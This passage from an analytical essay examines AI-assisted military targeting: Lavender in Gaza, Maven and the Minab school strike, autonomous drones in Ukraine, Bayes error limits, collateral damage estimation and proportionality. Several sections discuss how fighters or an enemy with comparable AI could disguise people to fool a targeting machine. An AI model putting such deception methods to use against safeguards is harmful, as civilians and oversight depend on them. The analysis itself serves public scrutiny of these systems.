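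The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and to assess for each attack whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

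Some of this disagreement is over the word "identify", since critics use it to mean much of what a database does when it ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. The two sides also disagree about the facts. The military described what its rules required and the officers described what they and their colleagues did, so both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the rules during the most intense weeks. Without the army's logs, outsiders cannot tell how long a typical check took or how often an analyst rejected a name.

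### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, KEYT reports.

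The mistake began years before the strike. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources took part in an unreleased Pentagon review. By 2017, a wall apparently separated the school from the base. A 2018 satellite picture shows a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Just Security adds that maps clearly labelled the school.

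EconoTimes reports from the same investigation that Maven then recommended the site for attack on the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Erfan, staff used Maven to prepare target lists in minutes, work that had taken hours in earlier wars. Some staff at Central Command expected the software to detect old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't do so for the school.

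Other safeguards failed too. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian harm prevention team from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm looked at the site before the attack. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had also scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Current and former staff told ProPublica that it was impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran.

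Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets had repeatedly displayed alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the account that Maven failed to flag the problem. Perhaps the alerts appeared in a different program, or perhaps they warned only that the record was old and not that the building looked like a school. Better software might not have saved the children if officials ignored a clear warning, but a more specific alert might have if the only warning was a date that also appeared beside hundreds of other targets.

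The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It found no evidence of military use of the school. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission found that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without properly verifying it. The mission considered this worse than negligence because the forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked anyway.

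Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, emphasises that the mission also rejected the idea that the missiles had been aimed at the base next door and gone astray. It found that the Americans had aimed at the school building, though that doesn't mean they knew children were inside. The mission based its finding of wilfulness on recklessness, and it cites civil society organisations that thought outdated intelligence and other verification failures were the most likely explanation. The reported commander and the outdated record may both have played a part, since the commander would explain why the site seemed urgent and the record would explain why it seemed military.

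The United States has publicly accepted little of this. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the strike "correlated" with an American missile. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that the delay since then was because failures that went back years had to be examined. By late October the Pentagon had not published the review, so the most detailed account of Maven's role relies on anonymous sources.

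### How much was AI to blame for Minab?

The headline of Erfan's article, that the Pentagon blames AI, overstates the article's evidence. Erfan also cites the old intelligence and the staff cuts as causes. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but he was giving his own assessment, not describing the review.

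The legal site Lawfare argues that the problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, not the use of AI. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that asking whether AI mistook a school for a base is too narrow, because AI can also amplify and entrench existing failures.

Old records have caused mistaken attacks without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers were trying to find a Yugoslav arms agency and marked the wrong building, and the databases used to check for such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address. An army using the same faulty record could have attacked the school in Minab without Maven.

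But AI may still have made the attack more likely. An officer who spends two hours on a site might look at a recent picture of it, while one who receives a finished list may assume the software has already done so. Speed also affects how many database errors lead to attacks. Suppose one in 200 of the listed military sites has since become something else. An army that attacks 50 listed sites a day without checking them will hit such a place about once every four days. If it attacks 1,000 a day from the same list, it will hit about five every day.

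Petraeus's point about the final decision doesn't settle the matter either. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. A person who approves one of those targets makes a real decision, but the software has already strongly influenced which sites that person considers and how urgent they seem.

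### Using AI to check the intelligence

Central Command responded to Minab by expanding AI's role. The military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven so it can reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more information from public sources and tightened its reviews of planned targets before an attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

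This seems a sensible use of the technology. The software has to find a reason not to attack, like the weapon Galliott and Scholz proposed, and a false alarm usually just takes up some of an analyst's time. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope an automatic comparison with a public service such as Google Maps would alert a person to anomalies. Maps showed a school at Minab, so even a simple comparison might have flagged it.

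Such a check would work less well where an army had no independent information. Maven cannot correct the military's official databases, so an error it finds can remain there and reappear in later target lists. A check that relies on the same faulty record would confirm the error. Pictures would not fully solve the problem, since most of the language models in Penn's test mistook a school for a military site.

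The military could judge the new checks by counting the planned attacks that commanders cancelled because of a warning and finding out what was at those sites. It would also need to count the warnings that commanders overrode. If CNN's sources are right, a warning that officials can dismiss for the sake of speed gives little protection on a day when they want to hit 1,000 targets.

### Drones in Ukraine

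In Somalia, Syria, Gaza and Iran, software found or ranked targets and people ordered the attacks. In Ukraine, both armies have a strong reason to let drones do more by themselves, because jamming often cuts the radio link to the pilot. The results so far are mixed. Matviyuk told Air Force Times, for an article on Ukrainian drone companies, that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because of camouflage. The article also describes the risk to bystanders as too high.

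A test near Bakhmut in 2024 killed soldiers, but it is poor evidence about the risk to civilians, because years of fighting had driven nearly all of them out of the area. Even a drone that attacked anything warm and moving would rarely hit a civilian there, though it would endanger civilians in a town behind the lines.

In July 2026 a drone hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, a failure of flight as much as of targeting. A drone can correctly classify everyone in view and still kill them by crashing. Tests of recognition software would miss such deaths, but any count of civilians killed by autonomous weapons should include them.

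### Does faster targeting lead to more attacks?

AI has made producing targets much faster. Vice Admiral Whitworth, the former NGA director, said that Maven could accept or reject about 1,000 possible targets an hour. He also said that a team of about 20 people using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Airwars reports.

Finding more targets leads an army to attack more only if a shortage of targets was limiting its attacks. An army may instead be short of missiles or aircraft, or its government may not want to attack more. In those cases, an army with faster software would need fewer staff but carry out about the same number of attacks.

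Targets in Gaza do seem to have been scarce. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told the Israeli news site Ynet that it used to produce about 50 targets a year there. During the eleven-day war of May 2021, a new AI-based system produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them, about as many each day as it had previously found in a year. The comparison is a little unfair because armies look harder for targets in wartime, but it still indicates that Israeli commanders had enough weapons to attack more places and were willing to do so once they had a list. Israeli officers have compared the Gospel, another targeting program, to a "mass assassination factory".

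AI's effect is less clear in the war against Iran. Airwars found that the first days of bombing hit far more sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign. But people ordered the extensive assault, and the United States has carried out huge air campaigns before with large human staffs. Maven probably made the pace easier to achieve with the staff available, and so made the order easier to give. In Somalia, either looser rules or Maven's ability to find more targets faster could explain the increase in strikes.

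An army can attack more without killing more civilians. Under General McChrystal, air attacks in Afghanistan harmed fewer civilians even though the coalition was fighting more. An army that wanted the same result could use the time software saves to check its targets. Suppose a team takes four hours to prepare a target and software cuts this to ten minutes. The team could spend three extra hours studying the site and still finish early, or it could prepare 24 targets in the time that one used to take. According to Bloomberg's sources in Iran and Abraham's in Gaza, commanders mostly used the time to prepare more targets.

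So making targets easier to find probably does lead to more attacks when commanders want more attacks but are short of targets. The evidence is strongest for the opening weeks of intense wars. It is too limited to show whether AI increases the number of attacks over a whole war, since a faster campaign might end sooner.

### What would a more capable machine have changed?

None of these programs came close to superintelligence, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of a far more capable machine. A more useful question is which of the deaths a more intelligent machine would have prevented.

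Minab is the clearest case where a better machine could have helped. Public maps, satellite pictures and an analyst's note all contained evidence that the building was a school. A machine that had access to all of them and understood them would very likely have noticed the contradiction within seconds, without having to infer anyone's intentions or detect anything hidden. This is good evidence for the optimists' view that more thorough reasoning could prevent some terrible mistakes.

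The Barisha case is harder. A machine that had recorded the whole area that evening might have traced the vehicle back to the olive press. That would have made it more likely, but not certain, that Barakat was innocent, since fighters can also visit an olive press. If most of the cameras were pointing at the compound, as Shabibi reports, there may have been no such recording.

In Gaza, a more capable program could have removed many wrong names from Lavender's list, such as those of people who had only inherited a militant's phone. It would also have identified militants whom Lavender missed, and detected more reliably when they were at home with their families. If the army had still allowed 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant, a longer and more accurate list could have led it to kill more civilians than the flawed one did.

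## Which mistakes would remain for a superintelligent machine?

A machine can attack the wrong person because it reasons badly or because it lacks the facts. The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data that the ship's computer had recorded, so a better mind would probably have saved the passengers. But if nobody filmed Barakat's vehicle leaving the olive press near Barisha, better reasoning could not have recovered its route. More intelligence removes errors of reasoning, but it removes errors due to missing information only if the machine can use its intelligence to get that information.

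In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes the same limit in science. He lists missing data and the slow pace of the outside world among the things that hold back even a very intelligent machine. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

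### The lowest possible error

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any decision rule can reach on given evidence. The best rule always picks the most probable label, and it is wrong whenever a less probable label turns out to be true. The Bayes error is how often that happens on average. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) gives the formula:

Bayes error = E[1 − max p(y = c | x)]

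Here x is the evidence, y is the true label, and c is each possible label in turn, such as "bomber" or "farmer". The term p(y = c | x) is the probability of a label given the evidence, "max" is the largest of these probabilities, and E is the average over all the evidence the machine might encounter.

A drone might detect 100 men digging beside roads at night, 30 of them laying bombs and 70 clearing ditches. The machine's data include these proportions, but its sensor picture is identical for every man, so each has a 30 per cent chance of being a bomber. The Bayes error is 1 − 0.7, or 30 per cent.

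| Rule | Civilians killed | Bombers spared | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack everyone | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Attack half of them at random | 35 on average | 15 on average | 50 on average |
| Attack nobody | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Even a superintelligent machine would make at least 30 wrong decisions on average without another observation. To make fewer, it would have to pick out the bombers, and nothing in the picture distinguishes them from the other men.

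A soldier who has only the same picture as the machine can't do better than the Bayes error either. Ramos describes a child crouched by a roadside who could be playing, hiding, injured or laying a bomb, and argues that soldiers can judge such a scene while a machine can only compute. But a soldier has an advantage there only if he knows something the machine doesn't, such as which families farm the nearby fields.

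In a similar real case, an American air strike killed five men who were loading a vehicle at 11.30 one night in Zhari, a rural district of southern Afghanistan. A US spokeswoman said they were militants putting explosives in a van, while the district police chief said they were farmers putting cucumbers in a taxi, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Afghan police claim US airstrike killed five farmers*.

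The digging example gives the probabilities, but an army would have to estimate the Bayes error from samples, which is difficult when the evidence is complex. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) compares ways of doing so. In one group of tests with samples of 2,500, the best method had a margin of error of about 1 percentage point in each direction when the evidence consisted of two measurements. With 20 measurements, the margin was about 4 points in one direction and 7 in the other. Drone video contains far more than 20 measurements, so an army whose machine was wrong 10 per cent of the time might not be able to tell whether it needed a better machine or better sensors.

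### Getting another observation

The example depends on the pictures being identical, but there may be differences that people cannot see. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), people receive a few crude images from another universe and work out much of its physics. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from given evidence, but argues that it is far above what humans achieve. Two videos that a drone crew could not tell apart might differ in how deep the men dig or how often they look up. A superintelligence might notice such differences, and the true Bayes error would then be well below 30 per cent.

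But Yudkowsky also notes that a bit of data provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A million more pixels showing a man's back might not help at all in determining whether he was burying a bomb, though a single yes-or-no answer to the right question would settle it.

Somebody else may already know the missing fact. On 19 September 2019 an American air strike killed 20 workers on a mountainside in eastern Afghanistan, where they were sleeping after a day of harvesting pine nuts. Their employer, Aziz Rahman, had told Afghanistan's intelligence agency days earlier that they would be there. Gulf Today's *Anger grows at civilian deaths by US, Afghan forces* (2019) reports that he called again a few hours before the strike because he had heard that a drone was overhead, and that an official laughed and told him not to worry. The Afghan defence minister later said that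 the workers had not informed the authorities, but the version of the story in PBS's *Anger grows at civilian deaths by US, Afghan forces* contradicts his claim. A machine could have matched the camp to the planned strike without being very intelligent, but only if the agency had shared the calls.

Extra sources help less when people lie. Sharkey cites the Phoenix programme, an American assassination campaign in the Vietnam War. South Vietnamese officials put many people on its list for personal reasons, such as getting rid of gambling debts or settling family quarrels. A machine could expose some false reports by comparing them with other evidence, but not if the liar was the only source.

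A superintelligence would probably be very good at choosing what to look at next. It could predict what each man would do if he were a farmer or a bomber, then watch for the behavior that differs most between the two. For instance, a farmer should move along the ditch, while a bomber should stay at one hole and cover it up.

Suppose the machine now sends a small robot to look into each hole. The robot reports a bomb in 27 of the 30 holes that contain one, but also in 7 of the 70 ditches, where it mistakes a piece of pipe for a bomb. If the machine attacks only the 34 men the robot flagged, it makes 10 wrong decisions instead of 30.

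However, seven of those wrong decisions kill farmers, and the best rule killed none when the machine had less evidence. The Bayes error counts a spared bomber and a dead farmer equally, so a machine that minimises it can kill more civilians as its evidence improves. The attacks might still save lives overall by stopping 27 bombs. A second look at the 34 men, with the same error rates and mistakes unrelated to those of the first, would leave about 24 bombers and one farmer flagged. It would therefore spare about three more bombers.

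### What the extra information costs

While the machine waits for a better view, the bombers may finish and leave, or a bus may reach a bomb. Waiting is much safer if the army can close the road, but then farmers cannot use it either.

To get closer, a robot may have to fly low through gunfire and jamming. Its noise may also warn the bombers and frighten the farmers, and a farmer who runs away can look guilty.

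The machine would need weeks of recordings of the whole district, mostly of civilians, to know who normally clears a ditch. The residents would lose their privacy and have to trust everyone who could get hold of the recordings. The Lavender program drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's population to find people to attack.

The machine could also make its mistakes less harmful by disabling people instead of killing them. If robots could hold all 100 men for an hour without injuring them, the 70 farmers would lose an hour and nobody would die. The army would need many robots at the scene, and if this happened every night, the district's residents would live under something like a curfew.

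Lawyers who advised the ICRC disagreed about whether soldiers must capture an enemy when they can. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) reports that none of them claimed soldiers must take greater risks to spare someone they may lawfully attack. An expendable robot would weaken the case for killing from a distance to avoid those risks, because it could attempt the capture in a soldier's place.

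Sometimes it may be enough to deal with the bomb without attacking the bomber. The Nation's *More Civilians Slaughtered in Afghanistan in US Airstrike* cites a district governor who said that NATO forces in Helmand province saw insurgents planting bombs and attacked them. Shrapnel killed three children, aged 8, 10 and 12, who were collecting dung nearby. By the governor's account, the troops had identified the bombers correctly. They knew where the bombs were, so they might have kept people away and cleared the road later, although the bombers would then have escaped.

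Amodei expects intelligence to get around many limits in the long run. A superintelligence with years to prepare could design better sensors and station cheap robots along every road. But if it had only one drone overhead and ten minutes to decide, it would have to use the equipment already in place.

### Intentions that do not exist yet

A superintelligent machine could still misjudge people who have not yet decided what to do. A man with a rifle at a window may not have decided whether to shoot at an approaching patrol. Even a machine that could read his mind could only forecast his choice, and the forecast could be wrong.

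In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits prediction in ways that no amount of intelligence can remove. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If they grew tenfold each day, a measurement ten times as precise would extend a reliable forecast by only one day. This is why weather simulations become useless after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important parts of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, though they accept that nobody knows how chaotic the brain is as a whole. A machine might learn that three in ten men in a given situation will shoot, but be unable to tell which three.

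*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that an unpredictable system can sometimes be controlled. A double pendulum, which has a joint in the middle, can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration holds it upright. Similarly, an army could send its patrol down another street or call on the man to put down his rifle. The reply is convincing when the army has such an option, but it may not have one if the patrol is already under the window.

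A machine that could forecast behaviour well would also raise a legal problem. The law does not let soldiers attack a civilian just because he will probably join the fighting next month.

### When lawyers disagree about the answer

Even a complete record of a man's actions and plans might not settle whether he is a lawful target. A civilian loses protection from attack "for such time" as he takes a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about what counts as direct participation and how long it lasts.

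Melzer, who wrote the ICRC's guidance, counts preparing for a specific attack and travelling there and back as taking part in hostilities. Once a civilian has hidden his weapon and returned to other work, he regains his protection. Critics call this the "revolving door", because a farmer who fights at night is protected again every morning. Melzer replies that the rule protects people who pose no threat at the time, and that even repeated participation doesn't reliably show what a civilian will do next. But soldiers may attack a member of an organised armed group at any time if his continuing role is to fight.

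Michael Schmitt, a lawyer who took part in the ICRC's project but withdrew his name from the resulting guidance, argues that it ignores how insurgents fight. Bombers have often left long before their bombs explode, so the best way to stop them may be to find their hideout between attacks. Schmitt would treat a civilian who has joined the fighting as a lawful target until he clearly gives it up. If soldiers reasonably fail to notice that he has stopped, Schmitt thinks the civilian should bear the risk of the mistake.

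| What the man is doing | Melzer | Schmitt |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling roadside bombs for no particular attack | Protected | Depends on the case, such as how soon and how near he expects fighters to use them |
| Carrying a bomb to the road | Lawful target | Lawful target |
| Farming between attacks that he carries out on his own | Protected | Lawful target until he clearly gives up fighting |
| Cooking for an armed group he belongs to, without fighting | Protected | Lawful target |

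This disagreement would change what even a perfectly informed machine did. Suppose ten of the 70 men clearing ditches laid bombs last month, belong to no armed group and have not clearly given up. The machine may lawfully attack 30 men on Melzer's view and 40 on Schmitt's. More observation would not show which view was right, so people would have to choose a rule before using the machine. Melzer's guidance does not bind governments, so it does not settle the choice.

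Better information would still help with some of Schmitt's practical complaints. He objects that soldiers cannot know whether a man they once saw fighting does so regularly or only now and then. A machine with long records might know, and might also notice if he had stopped. But better information would not resolve Schmitt's objection that it is unfair to protect an irregular force's cook when soldiers may attack a regular army's cook at any time.

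Neither lawyer gives a percentage for how sure soldiers must be before they attack. Melzer writes that the required certainty depends on the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a wrong decision would cause. Somebody would have to turn this standard into instructions for the machine.

### Why fighters copy civilians

The bombers and the ditch clearers looked alike by chance, but fighters can also look like civilians on purpose. Game theorists would treat this as a signalling game. *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021) explains that the "sender" in such a game knows his own type and sends a message, while the "receiver" sees only the message and decides how to act. In a standard example, a man is either surly or wimpy, and a rival wants to duel him only if he is a wimp. The rival sees only whether the man has beer or quiche for breakfast. If beer scares the rival off, a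 wimp has a reason to order it too, so beer no longer shows who is surly.

In war, the sender is a fighter or a civilian, and the receiver is a machine that wants to attack only fighters. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) lists several ways in which a fighter can pass for a civilian, including travelling with a child. Suppose a machine never attacks an adult with a child, and 90 civilians a day pass it with one. At first no fighters bring children, so every adult the machine spares under this rule is a civilian. Then ten fighters discover the rule and bring children too. If nothing else distinguishes them from the civilians, the machine must either let the ten fighters pass or attack all 100 adults, killing 90 civilians and endangering all the children.

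The fighters gain from copying the cue as long as the machine spares people who show it, and a more careful machine lets more fighters hide this way. If the machine attacks only when the chance that somebody is a fighter exceeds 50 per cent, up to 90 fighters can hide among the 90 civilians. If it requires more than 90 per cent, up to 810 can. Beyond either limit, the machine would ignore the cue and civilians would lose its protection too. The law of war therefore forbids fighters to kill by pretending to be civilians, but insurgents often break the rule.

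A superintelligence could catch fighters who pose as civilians badly. Against those who do it well, it would need tests that burden fighters more than civilians. For example, walking through a scanner would take an unarmed farmer a few minutes, while a bomber would have to leave his bomb behind to get through.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) suggests that autonomous weapons should recognise protected people by their condition, such as being wounded, unarmed or surrendering, instead of by an emblem. This would help the many people who wear no emblem. A serious wound is also harder to fake than a red cross, although a fighter could still lie down and pretend to be wounded.

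A fighter can deceive the machine without convincing it that he is a civilian. *Deception in Differential Games* (2024) judges deception by its effect on the outcome of the game, not by what the observer believes. By that standard, a man with a bomb under his coat succeeds if the machine is still unsure when he reaches the checkpoint. If the machine holds fire while unsure, to protect civilians, it also gives him time to get there.

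### An enemy with comparable AI

Ordinary fighters have to guess which cues the machine relies on. An enemy with comparable AI could record whom the machine attacked and whom it spared, infer how it chooses targets, and design disguises that let fighters pass as civilians. It could also coach fighters to walk, shop and use their phones like their neighbours, and fabricate a year of phone records for each fighter.

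Papadopoulos et al. (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, simulated a simple contest of this kind, in which teams of language models defended an area against drones. For each intruder, the defenders saw a picture of a drone built into a stuffed bird. The real birds in the simulation flew towards the area much as the intruders did, so that the defenders could not easily tell them apart by movement. Copying civilians would be harder, because people leave many more traces than birds do.

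Each successful disguise raises the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* applies the same idea to protecting data, by altering the data to raise this error. The targeting machine could respond by changing the cues it uses, keeping them secret and checking people at random. If both sides reasoned equally well, success would depend more on who had better sensors, closer access and fuller knowledge of the area.

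An enemy might also want the machine to kill civilians, for instance to turn the population against the army using it. The enemy could plant messages on a farmer's phone that discuss an attack. The machine would have to consider who could have produced each piece of evidence and why, and an equally capable enemy would anticipate this.

Warnings like Aziz Rahman's would also become less useful. If fighters started reporting their own camps as groups of harvesters, officials would have good reason to doubt an honest caller. Rahman might then have needed to offer proof that was easy for him to give but hard for fighters, such as letting a robot search the camp.

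## Can the right amount of force be calculated?

A machine that correctly identified everyone in a town would still have to decide whether to attack and how much force to use. Finding the "optimal" force involves two tasks: prediction, which is working out how likely an attack is to succeed and how many civilians it will harm, and valuation, which is deciding how much civilian harm the success is worth. Armies already have a method for part of the prediction, and some have also written figures for how much civilian harm is acceptable into their orders.

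### How planners estimate civilian harm

American planners call their method collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) divides it into five levels. An analyst starts with the simplest and moves up only if civilians or civilian buildings are still too close to the target.

At each level, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target. Its size depends on how far the blast and fragments reach and how far from the target the weapon might land. To estimate the possible miss, the analyst combines two distances. Ninety per cent of weapons land within the first distance of their aim point, and 90 per cent of the time the target's true position is within the second distance of its recorded one. The analyst squares the two distances, adds them and takes the square root, so distances of 6 and 8 metres give a combined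 error of 10 metres.

If the hazard area contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst looks for ways to shrink the area. Up to level 3, it covers everywhere an unprotected person standing in the open would have at least a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds. At level 4, the bomb must explode underground or inside the target, so that soil or walls absorb the fragments. The analyst then considers how well each neighbouring building would resist the blast, because the main danger to people indoors is collapse. Planners can also move the aim point or change the direction of attack, since most of the lethal effects are in front of the bomb. Such restrictions protect civilians but can put the crew in more danger or make the attack less likely to succeed.

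If civilians are still at risk, level 5 estimates the casualties in each building:

casualties = floor area × share affected × people per unit of floor area × casualty factor

The number of people depends on what the building is for and on the time of day. The casualty factor is either 1, for people outdoors or close to the explosion, or 0.25, for people in buildings that only the outer part of the hazard area reaches.

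A three-storey block of flats measuring 100 by 50 feet has 15,000 square feet of floor. Suppose a bomb next door would affect 40 per cent of it, or 6,000 square feet, and each 1,000 square feet holds 4 people at night and 1.5 by day. The affected part would then hold 24 people at night and 9 by day. With a casualty factor of 0.25, the estimate is 6 casualties at night and about 2 by day. If the block were slightly closer, the factor would be 1 and the night estimate would rise to 24.

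The commander compares the estimate with a number in the rules of engagement, the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". If the estimate is higher, the decision normally goes to someone more senior. With a cut-off of 5, the commander could approve the daytime attack on the target next to the flats but would have to refer the night attack to someone more senior. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the cut-off the "primary decision aid" at this level.

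A cut-off determines who may approve an attack, not whether the attack is proportionate. Five casualties could be far too many if the target is a single lorry. The cut-off also applies to each attack separately, so a commander could order 200 attacks with an estimate of 4 casualties each, an expected total of 800, without any attack exceeding a cut-off of 5.

The trade publication Defense Daily reports that numerical cut-offs became common in the American campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and that the Pentagon removed them from its doctrine in 2018. The allowances that Israeli officers described in Gaza were similar, but the number depended on the target's rank. French doctrine from CICDE (2014), the armed forces' joint doctrine centre, presents damage estimation as an aid to decisions "rather than a restrictive framework".

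### How accurate are the estimates?

Nobody outside the armed forces knows how accurate their estimates of civilian harm are, and the armed forces may not know either. According to Defense Daily, a 2018 study co-written by Larry Lewis found that the US military had never calibrated its estimation process with real-world data. Experts had first called for such a check in 2010. If the estimates are too high, commanders call off attacks that would have harmed nobody, and if they are too low, commanders approve attacks that kill more people than they expected.

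The method's tables round distances up, which makes the estimates more cautious. But the method leaves out people walking or driving past, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, which happen when a bomb sets off fuel or ammunition at the target. It also doesn't apply to tank guns and many aircraft cannon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that casualty analysis is "not an exact science" and forbid analysts to present the result as a precise count.

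In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives stored there blew up, wrecking the surrounding neighbourhood and killing at least 70 people. The damage estimate made before the strike listed only a shed as at risk, according to The Intercept (2022). The officer in charge of targets wrote afterwards that "secondary effects are impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy."

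That is too pessimistic, because planners knew that the factory made car bombs and could expect explosives there, even if they didn't know how much. If they had put the chance of an explosion that killed 70 people at one in ten, they would have added seven expected deaths to their estimate. A more capable machine could do this sort of calculation routinely, simulate how each building would collapse instead of choosing between two casualty factors, and update the forecast when a bus came round the corner. It would still have to estimate what happens after a launch it can't reverse. Heller notes that a cruise missile may take up to 15 minutes to arrive, and many people can walk into a street in that time.

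The military would need accurate counts of the dead to calibrate the forecasts. The New York Times found that American bombs almost always hit their aim points, but its reporters on the ground found hundreds of civilian deaths that the military had not counted. Airwars has tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the American-led campaign against Islamic State, while the coalition has admitted 1,437 casualties. One attack that the coalition admitted, in Mosul in January 2017, killed at least 15 civilians through what the military called "unexpected collateral damage". If planners forecast two deaths, six people die, and the official record lists one, a machine trained on that record would register the forecast as too high and lower the next one.

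Every estimate also assumes that the target is what the planners think it is. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that the children killed in Minab were not incidental casualties of an attack on something else. If planners believe a building is purely military, they count the civilians around it but not the people inside.

### Perfect predictions can leave the choice open

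Suppose a machine has solved all these problems and its predictions are perfect. An army wants to destroy a rocket launcher in a town, and the machine offers two options.

| | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 90% | 4 |
| Wait until evening | 60% | 0.5 |

Striking now is better for the mission and waiting is better for the residents. To choose between them by calculation, somebody has to state how many civilian lives it is worth losing to destroy the launcher. If that number is V, striking now comes out ahead when

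0.9V − 4 > 0.6V − 0.5

which simplifies to 0.3V > 3.5, or V > 11.7. So the machine should strike now if destroying the launcher is worth about 12 civilian lives or more, and wait if it is worth less. The predictions tell us where the threshold is, but not which side of it the launcher falls on.

Better predictions can change the threshold substantially. If waiting actually had a 70 per cent chance of success, the launcher would have to be worth 17.5 lives to justify striking now. An army with poor forecasts can therefore make the wrong choice even if it is certain about its values.

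A very intelligent machine might also find a third option. If a smaller weapon or a different approach had a 92 per cent chance of success and 0.3 expected deaths, it would beat the other two options on both counts, and nobody would need to put a value on the launcher. The harm-minimising step in Arkin's ethical governor was a crude search for such options. Heller gives the extreme example of a drone, from a campaign film against autonomous weapons, that kills one person with three grams of explosive. If the drone targets the right person, the expected number of civilian deaths is zero.

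This is the best argument that a superintelligence could use force better than people do. Many civilians have died in attacks that probably had a less harmful and equally effective alternative. But after the machine has found all the good options, it may still have to choose between one that is more effective and one that is safer for civilians.

### Can lives and military gains share a scale?

Sharkey argues that the value V does not exist objectively. He writes that there is no known metric for disproportionate suffering and no way to state what killing an insurgent is worth in children's lives. Heller reports similar objections from other scholars. Peter Asaro argues that these values are not fixed in advance, because people partly set them as they make the moral judgement. Jeroen van den Boogaard points out that the comparison is often between completely different things, such as a town's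 vital infrastructure and a tank with four soldiers in it.

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to test whether two things share a precise scale. Suppose a commander cannot decide between striking now and waiting, and the machine then reports that waiting would cause 0.4 expected deaths instead of 0.5. If the two options had been exactly equal, this small improvement should settle the matter, but most people would remain undecided. A machine that had set V at 11.8 would strike now at 0.5 expected deaths and wait at 0.4, because the improvement raises the threshold for striking from 11.7 to 12. It would be treating a rough human judgement as accurate to a fraction of a life.

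Even so, people can compare many things without a precise scale. Sharkey accepts that nobody could justify wiping out a city to kill Osama bin Laden. He also accepts that if an enemy force carried weapons able to kill a city's population, one could weigh the civilians an attack would kill against those it would save. A machine could act in the clear cases and hold fire or ask a person in the rest. How much this would help depends on how many cases are clear, which nobody seems to have measured.

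Elliot Winter, a legal scholar whom Heller cites, proposes comparing the number of people an attack kills or injures with the number of deaths and injuries it prevents. If the launcher's rockets would otherwise kill 20 people, destroying it is worth 20 lives and the army should strike now. Much of the valuation then becomes prediction, which a superintelligence might do very well. It could also account for what would have happened without the attack, as Sharkey thinks a proper calculation should. If the enemy can replace the launcher by the next morning, destroying it saves very few people.

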